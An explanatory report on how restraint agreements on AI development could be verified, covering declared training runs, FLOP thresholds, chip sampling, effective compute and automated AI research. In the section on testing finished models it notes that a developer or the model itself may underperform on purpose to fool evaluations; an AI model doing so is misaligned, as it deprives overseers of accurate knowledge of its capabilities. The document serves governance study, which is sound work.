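# Verifying limits on AI development when AI systems do the research

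## What a declared training run lets a verifier check

In AI governance, verification means checking whether companies or states are keeping a restraint agreement, a commitment between them to limit, delay or stop some kind of AI development. Since about 2023, researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could do this, and nearly all of that work starts from the training run, a bounded computation that produces a model or a new version of one. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, so a developer can declare one in advance and a verifier can inspect it, much as an arms inspector visits a declared missile base. AI systems now carry out a growing share of AI research themselves, and the progress they make does not have to come from a run of this kind. How much a verifier would lose as a result depends on how much a declared run lets it check.

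### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Developers make a model by working in stages to find good values for its weights.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this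 loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

A later stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which training can resume or branch off. Developers also mix and repeat the stages. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a model built from another developer's published weights, describes a sequence that first adjusts the model's values, then resumes pretraining on private documents, then trains on preferences between answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning.

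Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, without changing it. Both customers and the developer's own staff do this. Staff use is called internal deployment, and it can start months before a release or happen without one.

All of this happens on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Each of these operations is a FLOP. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second (FLOP/s).

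### Why rivals verify, and who does the checking

Two rivals may both prefer holding back together to racing, but still race because neither wants to be the only one holding back. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and argue that effective verification can make a deal workable. To do so, verification has to give reliable warning of cheating before the cheater gains a meaningful lead (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

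An agreement needs more inspection when the activity it limits is easier to hide. Harack and colleagues note that the naval agreements of the early twentieth century did without inspection because nobody thought a state could hide a naval build-up. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspection, and new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible. Computation is more like missiles than navies in this respect, because other states can see a data centre from orbit but cannot see what it is computing.

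It matters a great deal who the verifier is, because a domestic regulator can compel developers to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold for the strictest tier of models and must keep records of how they estimated their computing, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. From 2 August 2026 the office can demand information, evaluate models, require mitigation measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A domestic regulator can also usually expect less determined cheating. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence,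 says in its *Summary* (2026) of the verification literature that some tools meant for rival states would be overkill at home, since domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws.

A rival company has none of these powers. It can't enter a competitor's data centre or demand its records unless the two have signed a contract that allows it, and trade secrecy and competition law limit what such a contract could contain. On its own, a rival can study the public record and, once a model is on sale, buy access and test it like any other customer. It learns almost nothing this way about a model the competitor keeps in-house. Companies that wanted to know more would probably need a third party, such as an auditor or a cloud provider, that both trust with details they wouldn't show each other.

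A rival state may have large resources for verification, but it has few rights to inspect. Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the permission they require. A state can use five of them on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the suspected state's consent. The last two methods, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden use, need an agreement about the hardware. A treaty might assign verification to a joint body; *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a technical body staffed from certain signatory countries.

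The state is also the hardest party to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes an opponent that has physical possession of its chips and may spend billions of dollars on evasion. The inspected state, in turn, fears that the access that lets a foreign inspector confirm compliance could also expose the secrets it most wants to keep. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

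### The declared-run procedure

Most later designs build on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit proposed having chips log what they train, having developers keep a transcript of every training run, and monitoring the chip supply so that nobody can build up an untracked stock. Scher and Thiergart developed the idea into three policy goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that evaluations of a model are authentic. They do not claim that these are the best goals. An ideal agreement would restrict dangerous development directly, but nobody can yet define it well enough to inspect for it. The size of a pretraining run is a rough proxy that inspectors can measure.

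The procedure starts with the chips because they are the most tangible input and, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version, each country reports its data centres and the chips inside them, inspectors visit and use individual identifiers to look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras then monitor for removals. A data centre that has gone through this is a declared site. New chips are easier to track than old ones because cutting-edge chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

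Next the parties set a threshold in FLOP, above which a run requires notice or a licence, or is forbidden. Regulators have already set such thresholds, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the two best known. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP. Proposals for international agreements vary more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight and finds that only four name a threshold. The highest threshold for an outright ban is 10²⁷ FLOP, proposed by both Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre. The lowest is 10²⁴ FLOP, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty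 would also forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models and require monitoring of runs from 10²² FLOP.

To place a run against such a line, a verifier needs an estimate of its size. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept an estimate from the hardware, which *Thomson* gives as

C = N × L × H × U

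where N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak which the run achieves in practice. Take 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 90 days at an assumed utilisation of 40%. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so

C = 10,000 × 7,776,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

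That is seven times the EU threshold, seventy times the ban in the draft treaty, and a little below the old American reporting line. The same cluster would cross the various lines after very different times:

| Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Time on 10,000 B200s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring under the draft treaty | 19 minutes |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty's ban on further training of existing models; EU presumption that a model is general-purpose | 3 hours |
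| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty's ban on training | 31 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 13 days |
| 10²⁶ | Reporting under Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 129 days |
| 10²⁷ | Ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 3.5 years |

Three of the four inputs are hard to falsify in front of an inspector, who can count the chips, look up their peak speed and time the run. The fourth, utilisation, comes from the developer's own records. A developer who claimed 5% instead of 40% would lower the total in the example to 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. An inspector can guard against this with a second estimate, which multiplies roughly six FLOP by the number of active parameters (weights used to process a given token) and the number of training tokens. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives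 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10²⁴. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists agreement between the two estimates as one possible check on a declaration.

The developer has to state in the declaration what it counted. The EU total covers pretraining, the generation of synthetic training data, fine-tuning and other steps that raise capability, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. On timing, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit resources to pretraining. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter variant in which the company renting out the chips confirms that notice before it grants access.

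The verifier then compares the declaration with what the chips did. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of the run: the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. An inspector who retrieves a snapshot asks for the transcript that explains it, then tests the transcript by recomputation. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the declared training steps and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Doing this for a random sample of segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data centre that both sides trust, so that only the verdict leaves it. They also consider workload classification, which infers what chips are doing from outside signals such as power draw.

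Sampling detects large violations much more easily than small ones. If a hidden run used a share *f* of all chips and an inspector examines *n* chips at random, the chance that at least one of them took part is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Sixty inspections give a 95% chance of finding a chip from a run that used 5% of all chips, but a run that used 0.1% requires about 3,000 inspections for the same chance. Both figures assume that every chip keeps an accurate log, and the logging still needs development. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research before use, though inspectors with generous physical access could often substitute for the missing technology.

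The checks must also leave little of the site's chip time unexplained. Compute accounting is the argument that a site's verified work leaves too little chip time for a violation. The 10,000 chips in the example supply 900,000 chip-days over 90 days. At the same utilisation, a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 129,000 chip-days, or 14% of the total. To rule out a secret run of that size, the operator has to account for at least 86% of the site's chip time. Ruling out a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would require accounting for at least 98.6%.

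Last, the verifier tests the finished model. To confirm that it has the right one, it compares fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from the weights during training, testing and use. The codes must match. The developer also needs to keep the weights secret, and the verifier needs to keep the test questions secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a sealed part of the chip that executes only code both sides have approved, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a state. The tests themselves are weaker than these safeguards. A developer, or the model, may underperform on purpose, and MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

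### The five properties of a declared run

The procedure depends on five properties of a training run, some of which were already weakening before AI systems did much research. One is that a run has a start, without which there is no moment at which to give notice. *Thomson* started from other people's weights and expects later generations to start increasingly from its own checkpoints, until the original dependence hardly matters. A verifier then has to decide how far back to count earlier training.

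A training run also has an end, when its compute total stops growing and the weights stop changing, so the model can be tested. Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified old one. The total also leaves out compute used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, found that all of them attach their duties to training compute and none to inference.

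Large runs are expensive, conspicuous and easy to catch by sampling, but a run can cross a low threshold without being large. A hundred B200s at the same 40% utilization would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

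The fourth property is that the run happens at a known site. Chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly over fast links, which has kept large runs in a few big data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect a developer under a ban to spread a run over many smaller sites, and sites with 5,000 chips each might be enough. Harack and colleagues plan for the pessimistic case in which spreading out a run barely reduces its efficiency.

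Finally, a training run produces a single set of weights, so a verifier can test those weights to see what the computing produced. If the developer had instead used the same chips for the 90 days to run thousands of small experiments that yielded a better training method, there would be no final checkpoint to examine, and the gain would appear only in whatever the developer trained next.

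## How automated research moves progress out of declared runs

Besides running small experiments, developers can improve models without a new run to declare by doing further reinforcement learning, training on data that other models write, using more inference on each task, or writing better software. Developers used all of these methods before AI systems did much research. AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running code and using other software, can now do much of the work around the clock. A declared run can be checked because it has a start, an end, a large size, a known site and a single set of weights, and each method removes some of these properties.

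### Five routes around a declared run

The search for better algorithms has none of the five properties. An algorithm here is a method for training or running a model, such as the layout of the network or the rule that adjusts its weights. Researchers usually test a change by training two small models, one with it and one without, and comparing their losses. If the change helps, they run larger tests. A project can consist of thousands of short experiments with no clear beginning or end, and it can run on any spare chips. The product is an idea that may fit in a few lines of code. A declared run that uses the idea can look the same from outside as an older run, with the same chips working for the same number of days, but produce a better model.

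The main change with continued reinforcement learning is that a training run no longer has a clear start or end. The developer keeps giving an existing model graded practice for as long as there are tasks hard enough to teach it something. Staff can use each new checkpoint while training continues, so test results soon describe an old version. The work can still fill a large data centre, but much of the chip time is spent generating the model's attempts, which is inference and resembles serving customers. The gains may be large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has an index of capability that combines many tests. The best score on it began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

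Using AI-written training data moves some of the computing out of the training run and possibly to another site. A model writes worked solutions, programs or practice tasks, often in many versions, and the developer keeps the best for training. This is also inference, and it can happen months before the training run, in another company's data centre. It produces text files rather than weights. The later run still has a start, an end and a final model, but its FLOP total understates the compute that went into that model unless the developer adds the compute used to generate the data. The EU's total includes this compute, but an inspector would still have to work out which of the enormous amount of text produced by a developer's models ended up in a training set.

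A developer can get better results from a model without further training by using more inference per task. It can let the model reason for longer, have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or set hundreds of copies to work on parts of the problem. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts, and software can recognise a correct solution, then 22 independent attempts raise the success rate to 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%. The weights don't change, so their fingerprint still matches the one the verifier has on file. There is no training run to declare and no new model to test, and an evaluator who allows one attempt per problem will underrate what the developer can do with 22. Checks on the size and site of computing work better here, because the developer needs 22 times the chip time and somewhere to run it.

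Agents can also improve the code that developers use to train models. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on this skill. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training.

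Much smaller gains would matter at full scale. If better code raised the utilisation of the 10,000-chip cluster from 40% to 60%, the cluster would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days instead of 7 × 10²⁵, with no new chips for an inspector to count. An honest declaration would show that increase, but not an improvement that reaches the same result with fewer operations. The programming has none of the five properties, since it happens in small pieces on any machine and produces software.

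### How much of the research AI systems do

Most published figures on automated research measure how much code AI writes. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

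The amount of code written is a poor measure of research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

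The best example of agents doing whole experiments comes from AI safety research. Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is a good deal of the work in most research, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, $18,000 is a trivial sum to a frontier developer, and an inspector looking for large training runs would have no reason to notice the project.

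Choosing what to try next remains harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and had Claude models suggest a next step based on the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This sample favours the models because the human had gone wrong in every case. In 127 other moments where the human's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

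*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a stricter test by Epoch AI of whether models can discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper they have never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. So agents seem to do very well when someone has already set the goal and the scoring method, but much less well when they have to find the idea themselves.

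OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, though Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time, not discoveries. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software. Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which makes research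 labour itself a substantial use of chips.

Google gave the most cautious account. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

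The two statements may be compatible. The newspaper uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says it does not have one. The kind of help the newspaper describes could be a major factor in keeping progress on its old trend if new ideas are also getting harder to find.

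### Whether progress has sped up

In a 2026 report, the US think tank IFP described conflicting evidence on whether automation has made models improve faster. Anthropic's testing put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Part of the disagreement probably comes from which models each side can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the Mythos result can look like a single jump if only public models are considered, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

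*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the speedup that AI gave its research at less than twofold. In November METR, an outside evaluator that had studied Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was progressing at roughly twice its earlier rate and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration. More important for verification, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. If that is right, Anthropic sped up considerably without a matching change in training compute, the quantity used to set training thresholds.

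A faster trend alone is weak evidence of automation, though, because the 2024 acceleration came before agents did much research. IFP also thinks fully automated research might only continue the present trend, since good training data could run short or gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work.

A cap on training compute does not stop algorithms from improving, and they were improving quickly when people did nearly all the research. A verifier therefore has a problem even if progress has not sped up.

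### What a fixed cap leaves free

Researchers describe this with the idea of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

E = C × A

C is the number of FLOP in a run, and A is the efficiency of the training method relative to a reference year. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the FLOP needed in the reference year, A is 3. An inspector who checks chips and hours can measure C but not A.

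Suppose a treaty caps runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, and everyone obeys. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the largest legal run after *t* years can achieve what would have taken 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP in the first year. The table uses two growth rates chosen for illustration.

| Years after the cap | Effective FLOP if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Effective FLOP if efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
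|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

After two years, the largest legal run has 9 times as much effective compute at the slower rate and 100 times as much at the faster one. To keep effective compute constant, the parties would have to lower the cap by the same factor, to about 10²³ FLOP at the slower rate or 10²² FLOP at the faster one. The 10,000-chip cluster can perform 10²² FLOP in 19 minutes, and a run that short is much less conspicuous.

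*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate of about 3-fold a year for the actual rate of algorithmic progress. The estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, so it predates the research agents described above. If automation doubled the pace, two years' gains would arrive in one. Because the gains compound, 3-fold a year would become 9-fold, close to the faster column of the table.

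### How much computing the research needs

Research on algorithms also needs chips, and if it needed enough of them, a verifier could watch for the experiments instead of the final training run. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, tried to measure how much computing power this research needs. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various compute caps.

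About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip one generation older than the B200, and about half under a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts that level at around 10²¹ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s would take about four days to perform that many operations, and the 10,000-chip cluster would take less than two minutes. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design that all current frontier models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

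These quantities are far too small for compute accounting to detect. The cluster at the example declared site could perform 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the operator accounted for 99% of its chip time, the unexplained 1% would still hold 7 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for 700 research projects of 10²¹ FLOP each. Detection is even harder outside declared sites, where *Verifying Restrictions* reports that no known method could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

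Some innovations take almost no FLOP to develop. Nine of the 36 were more efficient ways of computing the same thing, so their inventors did not need to train a model to show that they worked. Testing them could still take a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Work like this would reach a limit on how many chips a group may own sooner than a limit on FLOP.

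Barnett's estimates cover only published experiments, so they miss failed attempts and most of the later work of confirming that an idea holds at full scale. They also leave out reinforcement learning and whatever the closed laboratories invented but did not publish. Actual research therefore probably used more computing than he counted. But researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so they could need less computing than past research used.

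Compute requirements were also rising. Excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP, the number of operations used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That would help a verifier, although both figures are still 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The 10²⁴ FLOP would also be spread over many experiments, each of which could stay well under the draft treaty's limit for a single run.

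*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a verifier more reason for hope. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the biggest historical gains came from many small improvements that help equally at every size, or from a few innovations whose benefit depends on scale. They trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the kind of network that the Transformer displaced. The benefit of several of the most consequential innovations depended on scale, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a change in the rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data.

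Suppose a new method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 16-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. It is then 8-fold at 10²⁴, 4-fold at 10²³, 2-fold at 10²² and absent at 10²¹. A group limited to experiments of 10²¹ FLOP would see no benefit and probably drop the method. *Verifying Restrictions* cites practitioners' reports of the opposite problem, that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. In both cases, researchers need larger tests to tell whether a method works at scale, and larger tests are easier to detect.

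The table of effective compute also does not account for scale dependence, because its formula uses a single value for A. An innovation that helps only in huge runs does little for a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. A low cap may therefore restrain capability more than a rate estimated from frontier models would suggest. The experiments covered pretraining, so they do not show how far this applies to reinforcement learning or to more inference per task.

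### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

Automation greatly increases the supply of research labour. If research needs a lot of computing for experiments, a shortage of chips will soon limit what the extra labour can achieve, unless clever researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. In *Verifying Restrictions*, Aaron Scher writes that the extent of this bottleneck is not publicly established, and he points to 2025 work by Whitfill and Wu and by Davidson.

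Economists usually frame the question as one of substitution. Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments, both set to 1 today. A standard formula for the speed of progress, giving the two equal weight, is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) expresses how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes the square root of L × K, and below 0 a shortage of either one holds back the whole. The table shows Y when labour multiplies and research compute stays where it is. The weights and the values of ρ are again for illustration.

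| Assumption | 4 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour replaces compute (ρ = 1) | 2.5 | 50 | 500 |
| In between (ρ → 0) | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| Labour needs compute (ρ = −1) | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

Whitfill and Wu fitted formulas of this family to data from four AI developers. In their basic model, labour could largely replace compute, but when they accounted for frontier experiments growing as models do, the two became complements, as in the bottom row. Davidson argues that compute would constrain automated research less than pessimistic estimates imply, partly because more capable researchers can learn more from each experiment.

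It is hard to tell from present evidence which row is right. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold increase in labour, and at that level the three assumptions give speeds of 1.6, 2 and 2.5. METR's estimate of about 2 is too uncertain to separate them, and Anthropic's research compute was also growing over the same period. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The rows differ widely only once labour has grown a hundredfold or more, and an agreement would need to be in place by then.

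If the bottom row is right, counting chips remains a good way to verify limits on research. A thousand times more AI researchers could at most double the pace of research unless they also had more chips for experiments, and experiments on that scale would take up a noticeable share of a declared site. The parties could limit research compute and check compliance with the tools they already planned to use on training runs.

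The case in the top row would be much worse for a verifier, because the small unexplained remainder at a declared site could then support rapid progress. However, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers takes roughly a thousandfold increase in inference computing, unless the models become more efficient, and that much computing is hard to hide. Its purpose is easier to hide, because writing training code for the developer and writing code for a customer put similar demands on the hardware. The inspector would therefore have to learn who was using the model and for what.

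Automation also changes how useful it is to watch people. *Verifying Restrictions* estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands. That is few enough that a verifier could interview many of them, and that people would notice if a group suddenly disappeared from public work. Copies of an AI researcher are much harder to detect, especially if small models that run on consumer hardware become good enough. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. A treaty might let inspectors read everything AI researchers write at the sites the inspectors know about, which it could never allow for human scientists.

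## Choosing a rule that can be checked

The parties to an agreement have to say what observation would count as a breach before an inspector can check for one. Under a rule against training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspector knows to count chips and hours. A rule against dangerous AI research doesn't specify what to measure, so two rivals who had both signed it could sincerely accuse each other of breaking it. Several of the rules that politicians and AI companies proposed in 2026 are nearly as vague.

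### Four tests for a rule

The most basic test of a rule is whether inspectors can observe what it limits. They can count chips and measure how long the chips run, but they can detect an idea for a better algorithm only through the traces it leaves in code, notes and later models.

A rule also needs a boundary clear enough that inspectors from rival states would reach the same verdict from the same evidence. A limit in FLOP nearly meets this standard once the parties agree which operations to count. Words such as "advanced" or "substantial" are too vague unless the rule defines them with a number.

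Secrecy matters because a company or state will resist any check that could reveal its methods to a competitor. A chip count reveals little about those methods, whereas training code shows how a developer makes its models.

Finally, the rule has to keep binding when research is continuous, which a duty to give notice of each large run does not.

| Rule | Observable? | Clear boundary? | Checkable without exposing secrets? | Binds continuous research? |
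|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Yes, at declared sites | Mostly, once the parties agree what to count | Mostly | Weakly, because better methods get more from the same compute |
| Ban on categories of research | Poorly, because experiments can be tiny | Only with a list of approved or forbidden methods | No, inspectors must read code and notes | Yes |
| Limit on the share of compute or staff given to automated research | Partly: chip time is visible, its purpose is not | No, much work has mixed purposes | Partly | Partly, because the allowance grows with the company |
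| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Only with records of internal use | Only if the parties define a new model | Partly | Weakly, if the model changes every week |
| Ceiling on a measured score | Yes, if the inspector has the right model | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if inspectors repeat the test and the score tracks capability |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | No | No, without an agreed definition | No | Yes, if inspectors could apply it |

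A compute cap is the easiest rule to check, but it is among the weakest against continuous research. A ban on research addresses the problem directly, but inspectors would have to read the research to enforce it. A ceiling on a score, such as the perplexity limit that OpenAI's leaders suggested in November 2026, is better in theory than either, but only if the score is hard to game. The waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the same month depends on being able to tell a new model from an updated old one.

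A limit on the share of a developer's resources that goes to research can still allow a lot of research. Suppose a developer may use 10% of its compute for automated research. On the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples, that is 1,000 chips, which in 90 days can perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for 7,000 research projects of 10²¹ FLOP each. If the developer doubles its cluster, it can double its research without changing the share. A limit on the share of staff is weaker still, since a company could assign all its people to products and leave the research to agents. Limiting the absolute number of research chips would stop the allowance from growing with the cluster, but an inspector would still need to know which chips were doing research.

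### Joining a compute cap to a ban on research

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines a cap on training compute, which is easy to check, with a ban on some research, which MIRI concedes is "normally a bad idea". MIRI thinks the cap would fail by itself because algorithms would keep improving roughly 3-fold a year. A single invention could also bring years of progress without warning, as the Transformer did when it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7. Somebody might also find a very different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

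The draft would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training runs would begin, and five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where runs would be banned outright. The limit therefore keeps large runs at sites that inspectors watch, but research could still be done elsewhere. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations he studied would have been possible with eight H100s.

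The parties would also have to keep lowering the limit if algorithms kept improving. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to check home computers, which MIRI doubts is possible and considers morally undesirable. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's executive council, could change the thresholds while the treaty was in force, but MIRI would rather slow algorithmic progress.

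The research ban covers work that advances AI towards superintelligence and work that would undermine the treaty's verification. A technique for hiding a training run across many small sites would presumably count as undermining verification. Self-driving cars and other specialised applications stay legal. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, running whistleblower programmes and gathering intelligence.

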